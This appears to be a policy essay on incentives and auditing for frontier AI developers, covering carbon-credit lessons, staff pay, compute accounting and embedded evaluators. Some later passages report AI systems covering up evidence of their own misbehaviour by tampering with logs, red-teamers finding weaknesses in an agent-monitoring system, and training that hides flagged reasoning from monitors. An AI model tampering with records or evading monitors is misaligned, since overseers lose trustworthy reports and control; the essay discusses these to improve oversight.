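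Only two factories had periods without credits, so the comparison of waste rates is based on very few cases. Not every factory exploited the rules. Two made less HCFC-22 in several years than they could have claimed credits for, and one of these was among three whose waste rates moved above and below the maximum. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group that opposed the method, reports that the World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended it. But so many factories are unlikely to have stopped almost exactly at a payment limit by chance.

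It is less clear that the scheme increased total emissions. The factories did destroy gas they would otherwise have released. The rules were also cautious, so some real reductions earned no credits, and one later estimate found that these reductions nearly equalled the excess credits. On that estimate, the scheme did little harm to the climate overall, but was still a very expensive way to get factories to install cheap equipment.

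### Changing the rules afterwards

Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that the CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, after its own technical panel confirmed major loopholes in it. The campaigners had proposed calculating credits from a waste rate of 0.2 percent, well below anything a factory had achieved. A factory would then gain nothing by producing extra waste. Destroying waste would still be profitable, because running equipment already in place cost less than $0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

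The European Union banned these credits from its emissions trading system from May 2013. IEMA's *EU Regulation 550/2011 published 8 June* describes the concern that high returns encouraged factories to keep making HCFC-22, which itself damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. The ban was meant to start in January, but a few powerful companies resisted that date, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EU moves to ban fake carbon credits*. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011) notes that the ban still let governments use the credits to meet national targets for sectors such as transport and farming.

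Governments that benefited from the payments had a reason to keep them. China taxed the revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 percent. If it had legally required factories to destroy the gas, the reductions would have happened without the credits, and the factories would no longer have qualified. By contrast, EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, a 2021 proposal from the US environmental regulator, would have required American factories to capture and destroy the gas without such payments.

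*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, argues that a better baseline would not have been enough. Suppose a company can either run a business that emits 10 units of gas or build a factory that emits 100. Equipment would cut the factory's emissions to 20, but the company will install it only if it is paid. The board would prefer that nobody built the factory. Once it exists, though, the board pays, because refusing would mean 100 units instead of 20. The company expects this and builds the factory, so emissions are 20 units instead of 10, even though the board always knew the true baseline.

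Calel adds that repeating the game is unlikely to help, because the company does best by always building. He recommends making the refusal credible or, failing that, paying for such reductions directly through an international fund. The argument applies most strongly where a company bears little of the harm and the remedy is cheap and effective. Calel may overstate how helpless the payer is, since the board did eventually suspend the method. A national government can also ban the harmful activity, which the board couldn't do.

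### Choosing a baseline for AI developers

Setting the baseline from a developer's own past use of a risky technique would create the same problem as the HFC-23 rules. Suppose a government pays 20 for each unit of compute that a developer moves from an opaque design to a readable one, measured against last year's use. A developer that used the opaque design only for the 10 units that needed it would collect 200 by giving it up. If it had used the design for 25 units last year, it would collect 500 for the same result.

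The government could take its baseline from a period that ended before anyone discussed the scheme, or apply one standard to every developer. That standard should be stricter than the industry's average. The 3 percent limit for HFC-23 was close to the average historical rate, so many factories could have done better but had no reason to. Companies can easily afford to meet a stricter standard when the remedy is as cheap as it was for HFC-23. But a readable design might cost a developer hundreds of millions, and if the government paid for only a small part of that, the developer would keep the opaque design.

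A payment based on the harm avoided can also be much larger than the cost of avoiding it. HFC-23 credits paid about 39 times the cost of destroying the gas because their price was based on its effect on the climate. In the worked example, a payment equal to the expected harm to others would be 2,700, or 13.5 times the 200 that the developer gives up. At that price, a company with no interest in opaque reasoning might build an opaque prototype to be paid for abandoning it.

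Calel's argument also suggests that training hazardous models becomes more profitable if developers expect the government to pay them to keep those models off the market. Once a developer has trained such a model, it can ask for compensation for not releasing it, and the government may prefer paying to accepting the risk. A government could avoid this by announcing in advance that it will prohibit certain models without compensation, but companies would have to believe the announcement.

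A government could fund safer techniques directly, which requires no baseline. For example, it could pay for closed copies of the websites and services on which agents practise, then let every developer use them. This would make strong containment cheaper without rewarding anyone for having had weak containment. But direct funding wouldn't work for every technique, because a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable gives up performance as well as money.

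HFC-23 was also unusually easy to measure. Inspectors could check how much of the gas a factory had produced and destroyed, but the payments still went wrong because inspectors could not observe what the factory would have done without being paid. An AI regulator would have the same problem, and its measurements of the technique itself would be less reliable.

### Publishing research to reduce the reward for secrecy

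A government can also make risky techniques less attractive by reducing what developers earn from discovering them. Plan A would do this through what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data would remain private, and nobody would have direct access to the models' parameters.

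Suppose a better algorithm costs 120 to discover and raises the profit of a developer that keeps it secret by 200, so the research is worth doing. If publication lets three developers use the algorithm and share the benefit equally, the discoverer gets about 67 and loses money on the research. Publication therefore makes racing to find secret algorithms less attractive, and nobody has to set a baseline.

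These payments do much less to discourage developers from using a risky technique that somebody has already found. Once an opaque design is public, every rival can copy it without paying for the research. Plan A therefore also relies on bans. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Researchers around the world notice, and the American and Chinese leaders eventually agree to ban the technique. A company that expects such a ban has even less reason to invest in discovering risky techniques.

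Publishing research would make such bans and payments easier to enforce. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR's investigators had to decide in advance which questions to ask AI companies about the risk of losing control of their models, and justify why each one mattered. Companies could then redact their answers, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said at the time that they did not use designs that reason in neuralese. If the research were public, outsiders could examine the designs instead of relying on such answers, and competitors would have the expertise and a motive to report violations.

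The most obvious objection is that governments would destroy very valuable intellectual property. The blog supports the idea but acknowledges that it would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Investors might also put less money into harmless or useful research. A government could compensate the companies, but it would then need to value their secrets, and the companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their worth.

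Rivals would catch up faster, as intended under Plan A. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that letting other companies and countries reach the frontier would prevent a few chief executives or a president from controlling the most powerful AI. The same openness would also help a developer less careful than the one that made the discovery. This openness would apply to developers' most powerful capability methods, unlike the AI Futures Project's rule that they publish research done with their safety compute.

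Critics also object that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to ban when governments disagree. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose, and that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but if research is public, developers could copy a dangerous method while governments argued about it.

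The history of AI research gives another reason for doubt. All 36 pretraining innovations that Barnett studied, including the transformer, came from published papers, so progress was fast even when competitors could read about important discoveries. Researchers gain reputations and better jobs by publishing, and companies can profit from a public method if they have more compute or customers than their rivals. Publication also lets many more people improve on each idea. However, those researchers chose what to publish and when, and companies could keep their most valuable methods secret, so a rule that covered everything would reduce the rewards further. It would probably do more to weaken the race for secret algorithms than to slow research as a whole.

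## Pay and targets for staff inside AI companies

A fine or a subsidy changes a company's profit, but the people who choose its training methods also respond to their own pay and prospects. Suppose weak containment would save a developer $200 million and cost it $300 million in expected fines. The company is better off with strong containment, but a team leader who gets $100,000 for launching by June, and whom nobody would connect with a fine two years later, is still better off skipping the containment work. The fine changes that decision only if managers make it affect the team leader's own pay or prospects.

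Salary does little to pass a company's financial incentives on to its staff, because it stays the same whichever technique a team uses, unless someone loses their job. Promotion has more influence, and its effect depends on what managers count. If they count launch dates and benchmark scores, staff have a reason to spend less time on work that doesn't help with either.

Internal compute budgets can also give teams a reason to monitor their AI agents less. Suppose a team has 100 units of compute for the quarter, and monitoring its agents takes 10. If those 10 come out of the team's own budget, it can run more experiments by monitoring less. The company can remove this incentive, without changing anyone's pay, by supplying the compute for monitoring from a separate budget.

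### What frontier developers pay their staff

Shares make up much of the pay at the leading developers. A Wall Street Journal analysis, relayed by Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, found that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per person across some 4,000 staff. That was 34 times the typical level at 18 other technology companies before they went public. After Meta hired away more than 20 of its employees, OpenAI paid one-time retention bonuses in August 2025, some worth millions. It also stopped making new staff wait six months before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep.

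Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares and options, an average of $44 million each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings vary widely, and estimates of the distribution differ. The share marketplace Hill estimates that 96 percent of staff hold more than $1 million, while the research firm Sacra, which counted only vested shares, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold that much.

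Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, vest over four years of service. They also carry a "performance condition", which is the company's stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Executives' awards work similarly. Dario Amodei's 2025 package was worth $17.96 million, of which $654,167 was salary. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists two vesting conditions for his stock units, the passage of time and the listing.

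SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, granted Elon Musk 302.1 million shares to replace an earlier xAI award. According to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing*, the shares vest if the company completes data centres outside Earth and reaches a series of market values, up to $6.6 trillion. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives the computing target as 100 terawatts a year. Neither newspaper mentions a safety condition.

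None of these reported terms ties pay to safety, but much remains private, so a company could be tying some people's pay to safety without outsiders knowing. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published individual researchers' contracts, their promotion criteria, or how they divide compute among teams. Outsiders also don't know whether the companies pay bonuses for launches or benchmark results. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* notes that even OpenAI's hiring materials don't set out one standard award.

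American stock exchanges require listed companies to have a clawback policy for recovering pay already awarded. The rule covers only executives' pay that depended on financial results, and it applies only when the company has to correct its accounts, so an AI agent breaking out of its test environment would not trigger it.

### How the same shares can reward speed or caution

Employees who own shares in their company gain from moving fast if investors value the company for being ahead. They also have a reason to be cautious, because an accident can lower the share price. Which incentive is stronger depends on how bad the accident would be and when employees can sell.

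This example uses invented odds for an employee with the average Anthropic stake of $44 million. Skipping three weeks of containment work raises the chance of launching before a rival by 20 percentage points, and launching first raises the share price by 10 percent, so the employee's expected gain is $880,000. Skipping the work also raises the chance of a serious accident by 3 percentage points. If the accident would halve the share price, the expected loss is $660,000, and the employee has a financial incentive to skip the work. If it would destroy the company, the expected loss is $1.32 million, and the employee is better off waiting.

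The right to sell early can reverse this second result. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35 percent after the company's 2026 results. An employee who sold 45 percent after the launch but before the accident would have only $24.2 million at risk. Their expected loss from the company's collapse would fall to $726,000, which is less than the gain from haste.

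Staff could also sell shares before the listing. Anthropic bought about $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026 from selected holders, including current and former employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI bought nearly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff that August, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.com.

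Options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, can reward risk more than shares do. An employee with an option to buy at $83 gains a dollar for every dollar the share price rises above $83, but loses nothing more if the price falls from $80 to $20. This matters less for Anthropic's early staff. The average purchase price on the company's outstanding options is $2.91, so their holders lose almost as much as shareholders when the share price falls.

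An ordinary engineer may not think about the share price when choosing a technique, because one person's shortcut rarely has a visible effect on the value of a trillion-dollar company. A manager, however, will notice a missed deadline. Equity probably affects executives' decisions more directly, and influences engineers' choices through the targets executives set.

Some staff also plan to give away much of their wealth. Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to donate 80 percent of their shares, according to Barron's figures cited in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* explains that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company will add three shares for each one pledged. Donors gain less personally from a higher share price, but they may still want it to rise so that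 their charities receive more.

Responsible practices, as well as money, can attract staff. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says rivals often look more closely at the practice after hearing this repeatedly. This is his own account, but competition for staff could plausibly favour safety in this way. The effect is weaker if candidates mainly want the company's shares, and Amodei increasingly worries that some do, according to the Israeli site Srugim, citing Axios.

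### Piece rates and injuries

Researchers have studied the link between pay for output and accidents much more in manual work than in AI. In *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury*, Bender, Green and Heywood (2012) compared workers across Europe who were paid piece rates, a set amount per item produced, with workers who weren't. After allowing for hazards, job characteristics and effort, they found that piece-rate workers were 5 percentage points more likely to be injured. But people who accept piece rates may already be more willing to take risks. In *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, Artz and Heywood (2015) partly dealt with this by following the same Americans over time, and still found more injuries among manual workers on performance pay.

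An earlier review by Johansson, Rask and Stenberg (2010) found harmful effects on some aspect of health or safety in 27 of 31 studies of piece rates. This fairly consistent pattern fits the evidence on truck drivers paid by the mile. The size of the effect is of little use for AI, because research doesn't come in identical pieces. Unlike a worker who risks their own hand by rushing at a machine, a researcher who rushes containment mostly puts other people at risk, which makes the AI case more worrying.

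### The cap on bankers' bonuses

Since 2014, the European Union has limited the bonuses of bank staff whose decisions can create serious risks. A bonus may not exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agree. Legislators blamed large bonuses for encouraging the risk-taking that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

Banks could comply by raising fixed pay. A banker who earned €1 million in salary and a €3 million bonus could still earn €4 million under the looser limit, as €1.33 million in fixed pay and a €2.67 million bonus. In a year with no bonus, the banker would get a third more than before. Some banks also introduced monthly allowances that they counted as fixed pay, until the European Banking Authority objected. According to the authority's figures, the average bonus for staff earning at least €1 million fell from 317 percent of fixed pay in 2013 to 127 percent in 2014.

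Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, compared banks whose executives were more affected by the bonus cap with banks whose executives were less affected. They found no evidence that the more affected banks became less risky, and several measures suggested that they became riskier. They thought higher fixed pay might act as insurance, because executives would lose less if a gamble failed. The study covered executives and not traders, so the cap may have affected other staff differently. Still, the study gives little support to limiting bonuses as a way to limit risk.

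Britain removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023. Its regulators argued that the cap had pushed up fixed pay, which banks can't easily cut when they lose money, and had reduced the share of pay that banks could defer or take back. Goldman Sachs later allowed bonuses of up to 25 times fixed pay for some of its London staff. Nobody seems to have isolated the removal's effect on risk.

A similar cap would disrupt AI pay far more. Amodei's stock units and options for 2025 were worth about 20 times his salary. If these were capped at twice his salary, Anthropic would have to raise his salary enormously or pay him much less. Replacing shares with salary would weaken his reason to race but also leave him with less to lose from a disaster.

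### Deferred pay and Microsoft's security bonuses

Bank regulators also make banks defer part of a bonus for several years and reduce it if losses or misconduct come to light. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) studied Britain's 2010 pay rules, which included deferral. British banks' contribution to risk across the financial system fell afterwards, but more of their chief executives left. Banks faced many other new rules in those years, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from deferral. In October 2025, Britain cut the minimum deferral period for senior bankers to four years.

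Deferring pay for longer isn't always better. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) presents a mathematical model of rules that require companies to defer managers' pay. In the model, a moderate deferral period reliably makes managers more careful only if they have good job offers elsewhere, and a very strict requirement makes them less careful. Leading AI researchers have good offers, but a rival that wants to hire one can replace the pay the researcher would lose by leaving.

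Microsoft is a closer comparison because it tied pay to preventing intrusions. In 2023, hackers broke into senior American officials' email accounts, which Microsoft hosted, and a government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. From that July, cybersecurity determined a third of the individual-performance part of each executive's bonus. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

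The amounts at stake were small for top executives. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus, and it paid him about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. In 2025, attackers used flaws in the company's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. There is no good evidence that the bonuses worked, but one such attack doesn't prove that they failed, since there is no comparable company without them.

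### Taking pay back after an incident

An AI company could hold back part of its managers' and researchers' pay for, say, four years and cancel it after a serious incident. This suits hazards that take time to appear, but the sums must be large. If a shortcut earns somebody $100,000 and raises the chance of an incident by 3 percentage points, they must have more than $3.3 million at stake for the threat to outweigh the reward, even if the company always identifies who was responsible. If the company identifies them half the time, the figure rises to about $6.7 million. Many Anthropic employees hold that much, so the company could attach the condition to shares that haven't vested.

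Staff would learn to keep the number of recorded incidents low. They could describe an agent's escape as a configuration error, keep fewer logs, or choose a model whose reasoning is too opaque to show what it intended. Companies outside AI have responded to clawback in a similar way. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan et al., 2015) found that American firms that adopted clawback for misstated accounts manipulated their accounts less, but made more spending cuts, including to research, to improve reported profits.

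Outside evaluators could discourage people from hiding incidents by deciding what counts as one and treating missing logs as a breach. The company could also let staff keep most of their deferred pay if they report a problem promptly, and the law could protect whistleblowers. Clawback would still work better for executives than for junior engineers, who may have had no say in the schedule that led to the shortcut.

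### Safety conditions on launch bonuses

A company that pays launch bonuses could withhold them unless the model passes specified safety tests. The team would feel the effect within weeks, without waiting for an accident. But staff would learn to aim for a passing score. They could train the model on similar tests, argue for a lower pass mark, or penalise its chain of thought until the monitor stops flagging it.

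It would therefore be safer for testers outside the team to choose the tests after training ends. The bonus should also stay the same if the team delays the launch to fix what the testers find. Otherwise, a team that fails the tests and would lose its bonus by delaying has a strong reason to press for a quick retest. Conditions on work that others can inspect, such as closing an agent's internet access, are harder to fake, but they cover only the hazards that somebody thought to list.

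### Separate pay for staff who can stop a run

EU bank rules require banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business units they oversee. An AI company could do the same for the people who can halt a training run. If a halt lowered the share price by 1 percent, a reviewer with $44 million in shares would lose $440,000. The company could pay new reviewers in cash and require existing staff who take the job to sell most of their shares.

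Anthropic already has something like this above the level of its staff. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and Financial Express reports that the trust's chair gets a fixed annual fee. But the trust can only elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

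The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Under the company's new policy, outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash, so the people who oversee safety will still gain if the share price rises. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, so he is well placed to propose linking that pay to safety.

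Judging reviewers by the number of reviews they complete is most likely to go wrong, because they can meet a target by approving runs after a superficial check. Paying them for each halt would encourage them to stop harmless runs, and having product managers rate them would discourage them from stopping any. A second group could re-examine a random sample of approvals and halts, and judge reviewers on the quality of their reasons.

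This is probably the best of the three designs to introduce first, because it removes a conflict of interest without requiring anyone to quantify risk. The reviewers would also need protection from dismissal, because a fixed salary won't make them independent if the head of product can remove them for stopping a run. The board's safety committee should decide whether to dismiss a reviewer.

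## Measuring whether developers keep to the limits

A developer's own reviewers can look up how it trained its latest model and which teams used the compute. A regulator starts without this information and has to work out which of the developer's figures it can verify independently. It can easily check the number of chips in a building, but it will find it much harder to tell whether a research project served safety or capability, or whether a training run penalised the model's chain of thought.

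### Chips and the size of a training run

Chips are the easiest thing to measure because other companies also keep records of them. A chipmaker knows what it sold, a cloud company bills for what it rents out, and an electricity supplier meters the roughly 150 megawatts that 100,000 H100s and their cooling need. An inspector can compare these records and then count the machines in person. The check takes more work when a developer rents compute from several cloud companies. It also can't rule out chips that appear in none of the records.

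There are two ways to calculate the size of a training run. One starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. If 20,000 H100s train a model for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, the run takes about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the true utilisation were 30 percent, the run would take about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 percent it would take about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

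The other way to estimate training compute is to use the rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 29 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first calculation relies on data-centre logs and the second on the model's design and training data, so an auditor can be fairly confident in the result if they agree. For a mixture of experts, the second calculation counts only the parameters the model uses for each token, so the auditor has to know something about the architecture.

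### Which compute counts towards the total

Neither formula specifies which computing work to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Estimates usually count only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

This omission mattered little when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to an article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Developers have since moved more compute into reinforcement learning, which can improve a model far more per FLOP. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77 percent, although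 the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also spends longer on each answer, so training explains only part of the gain.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the scores come from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent and used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

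Developers also use compute to produce training data and feedback. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by a stronger model, and generating that text took about 25 percent as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Reinforcement learning often needs a separate reward model to grade the answers, and training and running that model also takes compute. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student on those outputs.

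The table shows how much the choice of rule can matter for an invented model.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus generating synthetic training data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| The above, plus training the teacher model | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |

If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The Act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so generating synthetic data can push a model over the threshold. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Neither law lists the compute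 used to train a teacher model, which *Keep the Future Human* proposes counting.

Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total makes sense for a threshold meant to pick out dangerous models, because the student's abilities depend on the teacher's. It makes less sense for an annual quota, because if ten students learned from the same teacher, the same compute would count ten times against the developer's limit. A quota should count the teacher's training once, in the year it took place.

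Reusing an old model raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer takes a model that it trained in an earlier year with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it this year with another 2 × 10²⁵. The model's cumulative total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this year's use is 2 × 10²⁵. A limit on "training compute" could refer to either figure unless the rule specifies which.

When one company fine-tunes another's model, the law also has to specify whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the second company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead. The EU threshold scales with the original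 training compute, but R1-Zero's large improvement took only about a fifth of its pretraining compute, so a change that greatly improves a model could still fall below it.

### Whether a FLOP threshold is still useful

Critics of compute thresholds argue that regulators can infer less and less about what a model can do from a simple sum of its training FLOP. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, and nobody knows how to weight them. Connecting a model to a web browser or coding tools also makes it more capable without using any training compute.

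Anthropic's recent progress supports the critics. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator who watched only training compute would have missed the acceleration.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that no other measure has the same practical advantages. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate training compute before they start and regulators can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs that large. The article accepts that compute is an imprecise guide to danger, and recommends using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny.

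The critics concede much of this. In the joint article with Epoch AI, they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend most on compute, and they think thresholds may still help identify which models deserve attention. Some of the article's writers work for a company that such laws regulate, but their conclusion is fairly close to the defenders'. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long thresholds will keep identifying the right models.

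However, a cap does more harm than a filter when it catches a harmless model, because it stops the developer from building the model, while a filter only takes up some time on tests. A government can reasonably use FLOP to decide whom to examine first, but it needs better evidence before it treats a FLOP total as a measure of danger.

### Training, serving customers and internal use

Checking compliance with rules that reserve compute for particular uses requires records of what the chips were used for. Data centres run scheduling software that logs which job ran on which chips and for how long. An auditor could add up the logged time and compare it with the total time the chips were available, to make sure the logs account for all of it.

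Sorting the jobs into training and running is harder. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, and the chips do nearly the same work as when the model answers customers. Generating synthetic data also involves running a model, although the purpose is training. An auditor can see from the logs what the chips did, but may have to trace the outputs to find out what they were used for.

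Use by outside customers is easier to check than internal use because customers pay. An auditor can compare the tokens a developer says it served with its invoices and ask a sample of customers to confirm the figures. Some uncertainty remains about customers with close ties to the developer, whose work may feed back into its research.

The only records of internal use are usually the developer's own. METR's review of Anthropic identified three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. A rule on the age of models used for research would depend on dates like these. METR also compared the company's public and private risk reports with other internal data and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

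It is hard to measure how much of the research AI does, even with good access. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the figure comes partly from informal polls. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said an earlier survey of Anthropic staff offered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Logs of which code and experiments came from AI would be a firmer basis for a rule, though they wouldn't show which contributions mattered.

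### Safety research and capability research

A regulator can count the chips that a safety team uses, but cannot measure how much of the team's work makes models safer. For example, a better method for detecting flawed answers can help with oversight and also produce a better reward model. The researchers may not know which use will matter more until they have finished.

An auditor can disclose this uncertainty by reporting a range. Suppose 6 percent of a developer's research compute clearly goes to safety, 80 percent clearly to capability, and the other 14 percent to work that serves both. The safety share is then between 6 and 20 percent. The developer meets a 5 percent minimum however the auditor classifies the mixed work, but it meets a 15 percent minimum only if the auditor counts enough of that work as safety. Anthropic's published 6 percent, which leaves out work that served both equally,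 is near the bottom of such a range.

Two reviewers could also classify the same sample of projects separately. Frequent disagreement would show that the category was too vague to enforce precisely. Another check is to see, a year later, which safety projects the developer had used to make its products more capable. That would come too late to stop a project, but it would show whether the developer generally labeled its projects honestly.

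### The technique itself

Penalising the chain of thought leaves traces in the training code and in the records of what earned a reward. An auditor with access to both can tell whether a grader read the model's reasoning. The records are less useful for detecting the unintentional pressure on reasoning that Korbak and colleagues describe. For that, an auditor would need to test the model's monitorability at several points during training.

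To check for opaque reasoning, an auditor would want to see the model's architecture, which shows whether the model's computation loops, and test how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning. The test score may be too low if the model doesn't use its full ability.

Containment can be tested directly. In autumn 2026, one employee each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR, which had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring. Such exercises are very good at showing that a weakness exists, but finding nothing is weaker evidence because the testers may have missed something. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that evaluation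 results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

AI systems may also tamper with the logs, so an honest developer could give an auditor false records without knowing it. This problem has no parallel in trucking or fishing. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what these systems do as critical security infrastructure.

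### Auditors inside the companies

Most of these checks need someone with access to the developer's internal systems. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

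The developers and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both developers were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

According to Reuters, Anthropic had named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a fuller arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic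 can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms; SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work with other companies, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Withholding the architecture matters a great deal for a rule on opaque reasoning, because an evaluator who can't see it can test how a model behaves but can't confirm how it works.

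OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. According to ITPro, assessors may receive resources such as source code, training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. They will examine whether training encouraged this and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Checking compliance with a rule on the chain of thought would require a similar investigation. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

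Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues it falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the announcements.

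Time is also a constraint. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

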